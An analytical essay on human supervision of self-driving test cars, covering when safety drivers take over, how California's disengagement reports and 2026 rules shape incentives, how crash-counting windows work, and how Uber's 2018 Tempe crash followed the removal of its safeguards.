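The engineers could also have argued that waiting to intervene protects customers. According to Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, Tesla's tracker shows more than 12 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving under supervision. At that scale, a fault that test drivers miss will almost certainly appear in front of a customer, who may be tired or distracted. It seems better for a professional who is expecting faults to encounter it first. If waiting a second longer on a test drive exposes a fault that would otherwise injure several people, a ban on waiting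 could cause more deaths than it prevents.

This last argument is the hardest to answer, but it is a better reason for professionals to look for faults than for them to wait once they have found one. A driver can take the car into difficult traffic and still take over as soon as it does something wrong, and the fault will be in the log whether or not the driver waits.

The former Autopilot engineer's reason has a similar limit. The causes of a car's bad decision come before the decision, so the car will already have recorded them if the driver takes over just afterwards. Intervening "too early" in this sense means intervening before the car has made its mistake, so the driver doesn't have to wait until the last moment before a collision. Waiting longer would show whether the car would have recovered, which is useful to know, but engineers can often estimate that by resimulation or test it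 on a closed track.

The bicycle comparison fails for a different reason. A child who falls off hurts mainly himself, and a sensible parent lets go on a quiet path, but a mistake on one of Project Rodeo's drives could injure a stranger. Some of those drives were meant to train the software on cyclists, pedestrians and people in wheelchairs. These people would suffer most if a near miss became a collision, but hitting them is least likely to injure the driver, so they get the least protection when intervention depends only on the driver's own *K* and *H*.

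### Waymo, Cruise and the Chinese companies

Business Insider also heard from people who had worked at Waymo and at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned. Their accounts suggest two ways to collect similar evidence at less risk to the public. One company staged risky encounters on closed tracks, and drivers at the other took over at the car's first error.

If a driver takes over at the first error, engineers lose only the opportunity to see whether the car would have recovered. This rule is much easier to follow than one based on the chance of a collision, because a driver can see that the car has crossed a line or missed a stop sign but can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 2%. Engineers can also observe recoveries on a closed track, but only in staged situations.

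According to Braga's summary, Cruise and Waymo responded that they test rigorously in controlled environments or that their systems are fundamentally different from Tesla's. These responses don't show how their drivers behaved. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, thought that tactics like Tesla's were probably common. Her view is an informed guess, and the little direct evidence from other companies is mixed.

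Most of that evidence comes from the 26 safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed between March and July 2022. Eleven of them had worked for more than one self-driving company. The drivers reported opposite instructions. The researchers found that companies that cared most about efficient testing and good takeover data were more likely to ask drivers to relax their criteria for taking over, while those that put test safety first were more likely to ask for early takeovers. So Tesla was not alone in asking drivers to wait, but other firms developed the same kind of product without doing so.

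The study contains no evidence that companies scored drivers on takeovers. Companies usually appraised drivers on mileage, working hours and accident rate, and no driver reported that his employer counted takeovers against him. An appraisal based on mileage might discourage takeovers slightly if a long interruption reduces the distance driven, but the drivers did not complain of this. The pressure they described came from guidance about when to intervene.

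When drivers need the job, a manager's guidance to "be less sensitive" can be enough to delay intervention, even without a threat. Most of the drivers had no degree and depended on their driving skills for a living. One said he wasn't sure what he could do besides driving, and that it was his responsibility to meet the company's requirements. Another said that anybody who could drive could be a safety driver, and that he might be laid off one day.

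Blame for accidents also affects the choice. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the car was driving itself and nobody had interfered, which gave drivers a reason not to touch the wheel. A driver who takes over half a second before an impact she can't prevent may be blamed for a crash that would otherwise have been the company's responsibility. In the model, *K* then includes the chance that the crash will happen anyway, multiplied by the blame she would take for it.

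Drivers were aware of the problem. One explained that if you take over, you may be responsible for the accident, and if you don't, you have failed in your duty and are still responsible. Two-thirds of the drivers interviewed thought the way their company allocated responsibility was unfair. Even so, those who discussed taking over said they would do it, and one said he would even if it couldn't save the situation. Another said he wouldn't let an accident happen because he feared being held liable for intervening, but he didn't know what his colleagues thought.

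More generally, 21 of the 26 drivers said they preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One said he would keep doing so even if the car had repeatedly turned out to be right. These answers are reassuring about emergencies, though people tend to think well of how they would behave. But the answers don't show that the same drivers intervene promptly when a hazard is building slowly and their manager has asked them to be less sensitive.

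An employer can also use blame to encourage caution. At some of the Chinese companies, experienced safety drivers trained the new ones and took responsibility if a trainee caused an accident. A trainer in that position has every reason to want early braking. Tesla's trainer, congratulating a man who had just missed a cyclist by three feet, evidently did not feel that he had much to lose. (The Chinese system has its own drawback: a trainer who will be punished for an accident has a motive to conceal it.)

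The interviews by Chu and colleagues establish that instructions to delay takeovers existed outside Tesla and that some drivers followed them. But 26 interviews can't establish how common any of these practices are, even in China. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals from other drivers. Some participants may have held back criticism, though nine of the 26 had already left their jobs and presumably had less reason to.

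### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, less than a year after Business Insider's investigation. At first, the monitors on passenger trips usually sat in the front passenger seat, where they could not take over as quickly as a driver at the wheel. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that some cars in Austin were running with no monitor inside. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'*, reported that the monitors had moved into cars that followed the robotaxis. By autumn 2026, the company was also running a driverless service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi.

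Moving the monitor from the robotaxi to a following car changes her decision even if her instructions stay the same. She sees the road later and from a worse angle. She is also safe from a collision that would have injured her in the robotaxi, so her *H* is lower and her threshold will be higher unless something else compensates.

No public evidence shows when Tesla told its robotaxi monitors to intervene, or whether supervisors criticised them for intervening early. Tesla may have carried over Project Rodeo's methods to the robotaxis, or it may have told the monitors to be much more cautious because the cars carried paying passengers.

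Crash reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration are of limited help. Tesla had asked the agency to keep parts of its reports confidential, and the unredacted versions became public only in 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

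In both cases a person had already taken over from the software, and the takeover ended in a crash. The model's assumption that intervening always prevents harm therefore needs correcting. The published accounts don't establish why the monitors, who were in the car with a brake pedal in front of them, did not stop it. They may have had no time, assumed that the remote operator could see what they could see, or felt that it was not their place to overrule a colleague.

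Later filings have the same gap. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article highly critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) calculates that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven, and finds five crashes in which remote operators had intervened. The rising crash rate could mean that monitors were acting later, but it could equally mean that Tesla had removed monitors or sent its cars into harder traffic.

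Comparing the Cybercab's crashes with and without a test driver can be misleading. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the two months after the service began. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened during tests with a test driver in the car. The tests were at higher speeds, where any collision is more likely to hurt someone and the car travels farther during a second's hesitation, so the injuries don't necessarily mean that test drivers made the cars more dangerous.

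Tesla has meanwhile changed its customers' software, which now leaves more of the decision to the person watching. After certain errors, the software used to stop driving and tell the driver to take over immediately. The version that Hurd describes keeps trying to recover by itself. The writer Alex Roy and his companions used this version to cross the United States from Los Angeles to New York without a single takeover. The recovery feature activated twice on the way and worked both times. Their *K* came from wanting the record, since one takeover would have ended the attempt. That gave them a strong reason to wait, even though no supervisor was telling them to.

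The most recent allegations about Tesla's test fleet concern staffing. Javier Medrano managed the company's test drivers in Houston. Their work prepared for the robotaxi launches in Houston and Dallas in April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*. In a federal lawsuit reported that July, Medrano alleges that his team grew from 15 operators to 38, working three shifts around the clock, while he remained their only manager. He says Tesla's own baseline was one manager for every 15 operators. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) also describes a complaint about overstretched safety operators.

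Medrano was on call at 2:05 one Sunday morning in March 2025 when another vehicle sideswiped one of the test cars. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports that he answered the phone while asleep, and Kenney reports that he does not remember the conversation. He had asked for more support, and says the human resources department advised him to put his phone on Do Not Disturb. Tesla dismissed him on 1 May, which he claims was unlawful retaliation for raising safety concerns.

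No court has ruled on these claims, and they don't include an alleged instruction to delay takeovers. The collision isn't evidence of a late takeover either, since the other vehicle hit the test car. If Medrano's account is accurate, it is still relevant to *K* in two ways. A manager with 38 drivers on three shifts has little time to find out whether a takeover was justified, so any criticism he passes on is likely to be crude. The drivers would also have seen their manager ask for a safer operation and then lose his job.

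## What happens when interventions are counted as a measure of progress

Tesla's engineers wanted drivers to wait so that they could see what the car would do. A company may also want its drivers to wait because outsiders are counting how often they take over. Until the rules changed in 2026, for example, California required every company testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads to report to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how often its cars had disengaged, and the results were public.

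The definition of disengagement in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, covered technology failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. A computer can log a failed sensor automatically, but someone has to judge whether a takeover was needed for safe operation.

### The league table

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published companies' total miles and disengagements for 2017 in *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle “Disengagement Reports” Show Robot Cars Not Safe*. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a figure close to miles per intervention, but the disengagements also include times when the self-driving system disengaged on its own.

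| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 5,007 | 24 | 209 |
| Zoox | 2,191 | 14 | 157 |
| Telenav | 1,697 | 58 | 29 |
| NVIDIA | 505 | 105 | 4.8 |
| Valeo | 574 | 215 | 2.7 |

The figures are not evidence that Nissan was ahead of Zoox or that its software was 78 times better than Valeo's.

Nissan's lead over Zoox could easily be luck. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, Zoox's 14 disengagements in 2,191 miles are consistent with a true average of about 93 to 286 miles per disengagement. Nissan's range is about 140 to 326, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

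The gap between Nissan and Valeo is too large to be luck, but it could have many causes other than the software. One company may have driven on quiet roads and the other in heavy traffic. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, an article excerpted by Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, said that if he wanted to look good, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and do his real testing somewhere else. A company that registered but never tested would also look good.

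Companies also described their disengagements differently in their reports for 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). (ADS stands for automated driving system.) The rate depends heavily on what a company counts. Waymo's cars around Phoenix left self-driving mode at least once every 226 miles, roughly Nissan's figure for 2017, but in Waymo's simulations only about one of these exits every 210,000 miles had prevented or lessened a contact.

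The number of disengagements depends heavily on the human drivers, who started 86% of them on average in the reports for 2022 and 2023. A ranking of companies by disengagement rate therefore reflects the drivers' caution as well as the companies' software, and more cautious drivers lower a company's rank.

People made the comparison anyway. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, likened the yearly coverage to a horse race, in which pundits argued about who was in the lead and the leaders boasted of their low rates. He found it hard to blame them, because the companies were so secretive that outsiders had no other measure of progress. He also said that a company's next round of funding might depend on its rate. That is plausible, but it is not a finding about what investors did.

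Smith called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because they create perverse incentives. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), the commentator Brad Templeton accused the state of "pushing companies to do things that may be unsafe" to satisfy a measure he considered useless.

### One car, three drivers

Suppose a test car drives 10,000 miles and gets into 100 doubtful situations. If nobody takes over, the chance of a collision is 0.1% in 60 of them, 1% in 30, and 20% in the other 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the driver judges these chances correctly and that every takeover succeeds. The company's score then depends on how likely a collision must be before she takes over.

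| Intervention threshold | Interventions | Miles per intervention | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 250 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.05%, she takes over every time. With 0.5%, she lets the 60 mildest situations run, which causes an average of 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 collisions. With 5%, she also lets the 30 situations in the middle run, which adds 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. The score at 5% is ten times better than at 0.05%, even though the software is the same. Over a million miles, a fleet whose drivers use the 5% threshold should expect 36 more collisions than one whose drivers use 0.05%.

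The company sees the better score immediately but may not see the harm for some time. Even with a threshold of 5%, the chance of completing the 10,000 miles without a collision is 0.999⁶⁰ × 0.99³⁰, or about 70%. A manager who saw a collision-free record could sincerely believe that the earlier takeovers had been unnecessary.

Now suppose that the engineers eliminate the 10 most dangerous situations. With no one taking over, the old car would have caused 2.36 collisions in 10,000 miles, and the new one would cause 0.36, a reduction of 85%. But a cautious driver still takes over in the other 90 situations, so the score rises only from 100 to 111. The company could have improved its ranking far more by telling the driver to be less cautious.

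It could also have added 90,000 uneventful miles on an empty freeway, as Smith suggested. Its 100 interventions would then be spread over 100,000 miles, giving it the same score of 1,000 as the patient driver. The extra miles would waste electricity but endanger hardly anyone. An outsider who sees a company's score rise from 100 to 1,000 can't tell whether it has better software, easier roads or drivers who wait longer to intervene.

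The real cost of patience would be higher, because some of the patient driver's ten takeovers would come too late.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman mainly objects that the measure penalises companies whose drivers are quick to take over. A company that tells its drivers to be extra careful will report more disengagements than a rival that doesn't, even if their cars are identical. He expects the pressure to report fewer disengagements to affect borderline cases, where people can persuade themselves that it is probably safe enough to let the car carry on. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately trading safety for a better figure.

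He gives the example of a test car that runs a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants good numbers. She looks around, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go. Nobody gets hurt, and the disengagement never happens, so the record improves because the car broke the law and she let it. (The example is hypothetical.)

The measure can also make good decisions look like failures. If a company trains its drivers better and they start taking over sooner, its intervention rate gets worse. The same happens if it begins testing in the rain, which it has to do before it can sell rides in the rain.

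A sensible company is unlikely to risk a collision for a better ranking when the danger is obvious, because a serious crash can end a whole programme, while a poor ranking is merely embarrassing. I don't think Koopman's argument needs to deny this. But the deterrent is much weaker when the danger is small. In each of the 60 mildest situations in the example above, the company can record one fewer intervention by accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. That risk would feel negligible to anyone in the car, but a fleet that takes it every day will eventually hit something.

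Koopman also considered what happens when companies report only some of their disengagements. Suppose a company leaves out every takeover where a simulation shows that the car would not have hit anything without it. That seems fair if the car would have passed a pedestrian with 10 or 20 feet to spare. But the company could also leave out a near miss in which the car would have passed within an inch of the pedestrian.

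With this filter, a cautious driver can take over as often as she likes without making the company's figure worse. For the most cautious driver in the example, the simulator would find about 2.36 collisions among her 100 takeovers, so the company would report roughly one event per 4,200 miles instead of one per 100. A regulator can avoid discouraging caution by counting only the important takeovers, but then somebody has to decide which ones are important. Here the company decides, so the public has to trust its simulator and its choice of what to leave out.

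Koopman recommended that California stop requiring the reports and instead ask for measures of how safely companies conduct their tests, such as crashes. He thought the state's job was to keep people safe on the road, not to track which company was closest to a product.

### Did companies act on the incentive?

There is little public evidence that drivers waited to intervene because California counted interventions. Koopman, Smith and Templeton describe what the state's reports would encourage a company to do, but none of them identifies a driver who waited for that reason.

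Accounts from Chinese safety drivers and from Tesla's Project Rodeo attribute the pressure to wait before intervening to managers and engineers, so they offer little evidence that public rankings cause it. Companies also set internal targets, as Uber did for mileage in Arizona.

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's study, some drivers in 2022 and 2023 disengaged the automated system "out of an abundance of caution", and their companies reported it. So the incentive had not eliminated precautionary interventions or led every company to omit them. But reports of actual takeovers can't show how many more there would have been if nobody had been counting.

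Tesla monitors a measure of this kind. Reuters reported in May 2026 that two large screens in a Tesla office in Utah displayed the miles between driver interventions for Full Self-Driving. A former employee said that the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. The people in that office labelled video and did not drive test cars, so the screens aren't evidence that anyone on the road was under pressure. Two of them said they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when the software failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. The measure is crude because it gives each of those takeovers the same weight as one by a customer who disliked the car's choice of lane.

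Better evidence would come from comparing drivers who did the same job with and without the count. A company that tested in both California and another state could check whether its drivers took over later in California, in similar traffic and with the same software. Another option is to compare takeovers before and after the reports ended in 2026. If drivers were holding back because of the count, they should now take over earlier or more often. The companies have the logs needed to answer the question but little reason to publish them.

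### The case for keeping a public count

Some local officials wanted more reporting. In SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the county's transport planners asked the state to collect, at a minimum, rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, stranded vehicles and disengagements. They wanted companies to report every month and the state to make all the data public. They argued that companies in California had abused claims of confidentiality to hide the effects of ride-hailing and other services.

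A public count lets outsiders check a company's claims. Consumer Watchdog used the reports in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* to argue that the cars still needed people who could take control. The count is useless for deciding whether Nissan is ahead of Zoox, but it doesn't have to be precise to show that a company is nowhere near ready. A car that disengages every 2.7 miles is not ready to drive alone, even if a nervous driver caused some of the disengagements.

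SFCTA also partly addressed the problem of easy miles by asking for mileage broken down by place, type of road and time of day, because intervention rates vary with driving conditions. With that information, a regulator could compare city streets with city streets and would not be misled by Smith's freeway miles. The regulator still could not distinguish a cautious driver from one who waits longer to intervene on the same street.

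The county also wanted the state to set performance standards for several rates, including disengagements, and to be obliged to act against any company that exceeded them. I find this part of its proposal much harder to defend. A company loses some prestige when a bad figure is published, but it could lose the right to test if that figure triggered enforcement. The quickest way to avoid a bad figure would be for its drivers to take over less often. If California had adopted this standard for disengagements, the pressure that Koopman described would have become much stronger.

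### What California adopted in 2026

In April 2025 the DMV proposed keeping and expanding the disengagement reports. The industry objected, and the DMV removed the reports from the draft in December. It adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Companies that test with a driver must now report monthly on what the rules call "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of the regulation, defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of that work on a sustained basis. This includes times when the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company must report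 each time a test driver took over in response to such a failure. Reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect.

Besides interventions, companies report their mileage, collisions and cases of hard braking. Those that test without a driver also report vehicles that get stuck in the road.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety, because many happened for routine or discretionary reasons. It wanted data that reflected the system's actual performance rather than "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It described the old requirement as covering any switch out of self-driving mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old regulation was narrower. For example, a driver switching off the system for a lunch break was not supposed to be reported.

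The department's phrase "conservative safety practices" comes close to Koopman's point, but the department is concerned that precautionary takeovers make the data less informative, while Koopman is concerned that counting them makes drivers less cautious. A regulator could address the first concern by asking companies to label their precautionary takeovers and leave them in the count. To address Koopman's, it has to make sure that such takeovers never hurt the company.

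According to the department's summary of industry comments, the truck developer Aurora complained that broad definitions could lead to inconsistent reporting and that the public might misinterpret the results. Kodiak, another truck developer, said that disengagements were not a reliable sign of safety and that the extra reporting was costly. Daimler Truck objected to monthly reports and preferred that the state rely on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), federal crash reports and notices from the police. These objections are reasonable, though each company was also asking to disclose less.

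The change should help a cautious driver. If she takes over because a cyclist is wobbling and the car has done nothing wrong, her employer no longer has to report it. Under the old wording, someone would have had to argue about whether safety had required the takeover.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

At least initially, the company's staff must decide whether a driver took over in response to a failure, and the answer is often unclear.

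If a sensor stops working and a warning light comes on, there is little doubt that the system has malfunctioned. But suppose every component is working, and the car drifts towards a cyclist because the software wrongly predicts that he will move aside. An engineer could call this a malfunction because the car was not driving reliably. She could also say that the system worked as designed, that the design needs improvement, and that the driver took over as a precaution. The regulation gives the first reading some support, because "type of software issue" is one of the causes a company can list, but it doesn't define how bad a decision must be to count as a failure.

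SFMTA (2025), the agency that runs San Francisco's streets and public transport, raised this problem before the rules were final. It did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but thought the new term might be even worse than the old one because it "appears to be entirely subjective". The DMV had promised a reporting template with detailed definitions of each item. SFMTA asked to see it, and complained that the DMV seemed to intend such templates only for manufacturers.

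If an engineer decides that a takeover was not a response to a failure, her company doesn't have to report the time, place and cause in plain language. The company also has a cleaner record when it applies to test without a driver, because the application must state how many failures occurred in the past year and describe everything that contributed to each one. The other main requirement is not hard to meet. A company that makes ordinary cars needs 50,000 test miles, which SFCTA calculates that 100 cars could complete in 20 days if each drove 25 miles a day. The failure record is therefore one of the few parts of an application that could look bad.

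The cautious driver in the earlier example intervenes 100 times in every 10,000 miles, and in 50,000 miles she and her colleagues intervene 500 times. If the company classes every intervention as a response to a failure, it reports 500 failures. If it counts only situations with at least a 1% chance of a collision, it reports 200, and if it counts only the most dangerous, it reports 50. These counts give 100, 250 or 1,000 miles per failure, the same figures that the three intervention thresholds produced. The company can now improve its figure by reclassifying interventions instead of having drivers wait longer to intervene. This still gives the regulator worse information, but it is much safer for the cyclist because the drivers intervene as early as before.

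The rules partly limit this discretion. A company has to report a failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so it can't leave one out because a simulation shows the car would have missed the pedestrian. The department can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a reported failure, and it can suspend or revoke the permit of a company that breaks the rules. But a company doesn't report a takeover it has classed as a precaution, so the department would have to learn of it some other way, perhaps from a collision or a police officer.

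A more serious weakness is that the new count still rewards waiting when something has failed. The California DMV explained that the requirement applies only where a test driver takes over. Suppose low sun partly blinds a camera and the car begins to hesitate. The company must report a failure if the driver takes over, but it seems to have nothing to report if she waits and the car recovers after turning a corner. (The regulation also says that "all" such failures must be reported, which a stricter reader could take to include this one.) She can't know at the time how the engineers will classify the car's behaviour, so an employer that wants to report few failures still has some reason to prefer drivers who wait.

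The hard-braking measure, by contrast, rewards the driver for taking over early. A company must report each case in which the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These are physical quantities, so there is less to argue about. Because the rule covers only braking by the automated system, a driver who takes over before the system brakes hard prevents a reportable event.

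The requirement to report braking will hardly apply in San Francisco, where companies have done most of their automated driving in California. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has virtually no roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, apart from freeways, so the city will probably produce no braking reports. Pedestrians and cyclists are rare on freeways. The agency asked the state to include at least any braking that involved them, whatever the speed limit, but the final rule kept the 35 mph minimum.

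### How long after a takeover does a crash still count?

Definitions matter just as much when a company counts crashes. If a driver takes over and then crashes, someone has to decide whether the crash counts against the software or the driver. The usual solution is a counting window, a fixed time after the takeover during which a crash still counts against the software.

According to Reuters, Tesla's safety statistics include crashes that happen while Full Self-Driving is on or within five seconds after it is turned off. The US government requires carmakers to report crashes using a 30-second window. At 40 mph, a car covers about 90 metres in five seconds and more than 500 metres in 30 seconds.

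Suppose the software steers into the wrong lane at a junction. The driver takes over, spends eight seconds trying to get back, and hits an oncoming car. The federal data include the crash, but Tesla's statistics leave it out even though the software created the danger. Suppose another driver turns the software off as she leaves the freeway, and 20 seconds later runs into a queue at the traffic lights because she is looking at her phone. The federal data include her crash too, although the software had nothing to do with it.

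The right window therefore depends on what the data is for. A government looking for defects is better off collecting too many crashes than too few, because investigators can discard the irrelevant ones. A company calculating a crash rate has a better case for a short window, and five seconds should be enough to catch most crashes that follow a last-moment takeover. Tesla could answer the objection by publishing its results for both windows. But it keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra 25 seconds would change the results.

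Tesla's claim that cars using its driver-assistance systems went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver depended partly on how it defined a crash. The company compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often less severe. When a former government statistician compared airbag crashes in both groups for Reuters, the ratio fell to about three, and he cautioned that the comparison still had other flaws.

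A counting window also affects what a company gains from a takeover. Without one, a driver who grabbed the wheel half a second before an impact would remove the crash from the software's record. Windows of five and 30 seconds both prevent that, but with a five-second window, a company's figures still improve if the software disengages six seconds before a crash and leaves the driver to deal with it. With a 30-second window, software driving at 40 mph would have to disengage about a third of a mile before the crash to avoid being counted, which would usually leave an attentive driver enough room to stop.

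## How Uber's Arizona trial lost its safeguards before the fatal crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency also found that Uber had removed several safeguards that might have saved Herzberg despite the driver's distraction.

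### Forty cars and an 11.2-mile loop

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had 40 modified Volvo SUVs, 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the crash lists ten teams of operators, whose shifts together covered 5 a.m. to 3:30 the next morning. The operators did most of their testing on an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe. By the night of the crash, Uber's cars had driven a loop there about 50,000 times, and the operator of the car that crashed had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode.

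This repetition produced many miles, but Uber made poor use of some of what its operators saw. They told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. Yet the engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. A former engineer told Business Insider, which investigated the unit in 2018, that the operators felt they were going around in circles while their feedback changed nothing.

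Uber's written instructions on taking over were sensible. Operators had to hover over the controls and take over if the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane, left its route or did anything else unsafe. By contrast, drivers on Tesla's critical intervention team took over only to prevent a collision.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one operator.

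Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching from two operators per car to one. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone, and the change allowed it to run more cars. Employees similarly told Business Insider that the change let the unit log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers.

The two reasons are compatible, since the tablet made it possible to drop the second operator and Uber could gain extra miles by doing so. But the tablet replaced only the second operator's laptop. The remaining operator now also had to make notes, which meant looking away from the road. One software engineer compared this to drivers watching their phones 10 to 15% of the time.

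The second operator could also have spotted a hazard the first had missed, or reminded her to watch the road. An operator would be unlikely to stream a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times report that Morris (2018) cites in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*.

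Supervisors could have made up for some of the loss, since every car had a camera facing the operator. But they rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissal. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before that night.

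### Why the car could not brake hard

The Volvo came with an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) gives investigators' initial explanation, that Uber didn't want the car to slow down erratically during tests. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber and Volvo agreed on two technical reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

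These were real engineering problems, but Uber had solved both by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its own system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo stood to benefit from a good result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the system either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

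Brad Templeton defended the general practice of switching off a carmaker's system in a comment below his article *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018). He argued that a well-designed self-driving car should already have something better, so a second system only adds complexity. He added that Uber's car did not meet that standard.

Uber had restricted its own software's braking as well. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the rules. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It also did so if the braking would have to build up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then went through the following steps:

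1. It suppressed its planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the hazard was still there, and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, it braked.
3. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

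The first step made the second less likely to work. A car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second, so a collision could become unavoidable during the pause.

Uber said it introduced the pause because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a crash behind it. The company's records give this worry some support. Its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber car. (The records don't show how many of these followed hard braking.)

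Business Insider's sources suggested that the unit's leaders were also motivated by fear that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut the unit down. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Boing Boing (2018), quoting the New York Times, reported that the Arizona team wanted his ride to go without human intervention.

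In November 2017, a product document set an ambitious limit of one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Leaked figures published by MyJoyOnline show that at the start of 2017 the cars averaged 4.5 miles between bad experiences, such as hard stops and jerky driving. At that rate, a passenger would have had two or three on one lap of the Tempe loop.

Two days after the product document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They restored some of its ability to swerve a few weeks later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that they did this to give the chief executive a smoother ride. The email gave a safety reason, and one engineer who had worked closely with the head of the unit blamed the unit's problems on poor communication between teams. Still, a manager who wanted a smoother ride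 had little reason to question a safety argument for a change that would provide one.

That argument was circular. The engineers wrote that emergency manoeuvres were risky if the operator "does not take over in time" and other drivers were not paying attention. Yet they left hard braking entirely to the operator, which was safe only if she took over in time. Only weeks earlier, Uber had removed her colleague and given her the tablet to look at.

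Such cuts add up. Suppose that in a dangerous situation Uber's software, its operators and Volvo's braking each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand situations. Switching off Volvo's braking raises the chance that every remaining safeguard fails to one in a hundred. If an operator working alone misses twice as many hazards, it rises to one in fifty, twenty times the original risk. Each team might consider its own change acceptable, especially if it didn't know about the other. The engineer who complained of poor communication said that one team at Uber would not know that another had disabled a feature.

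### The last 5.6 seconds

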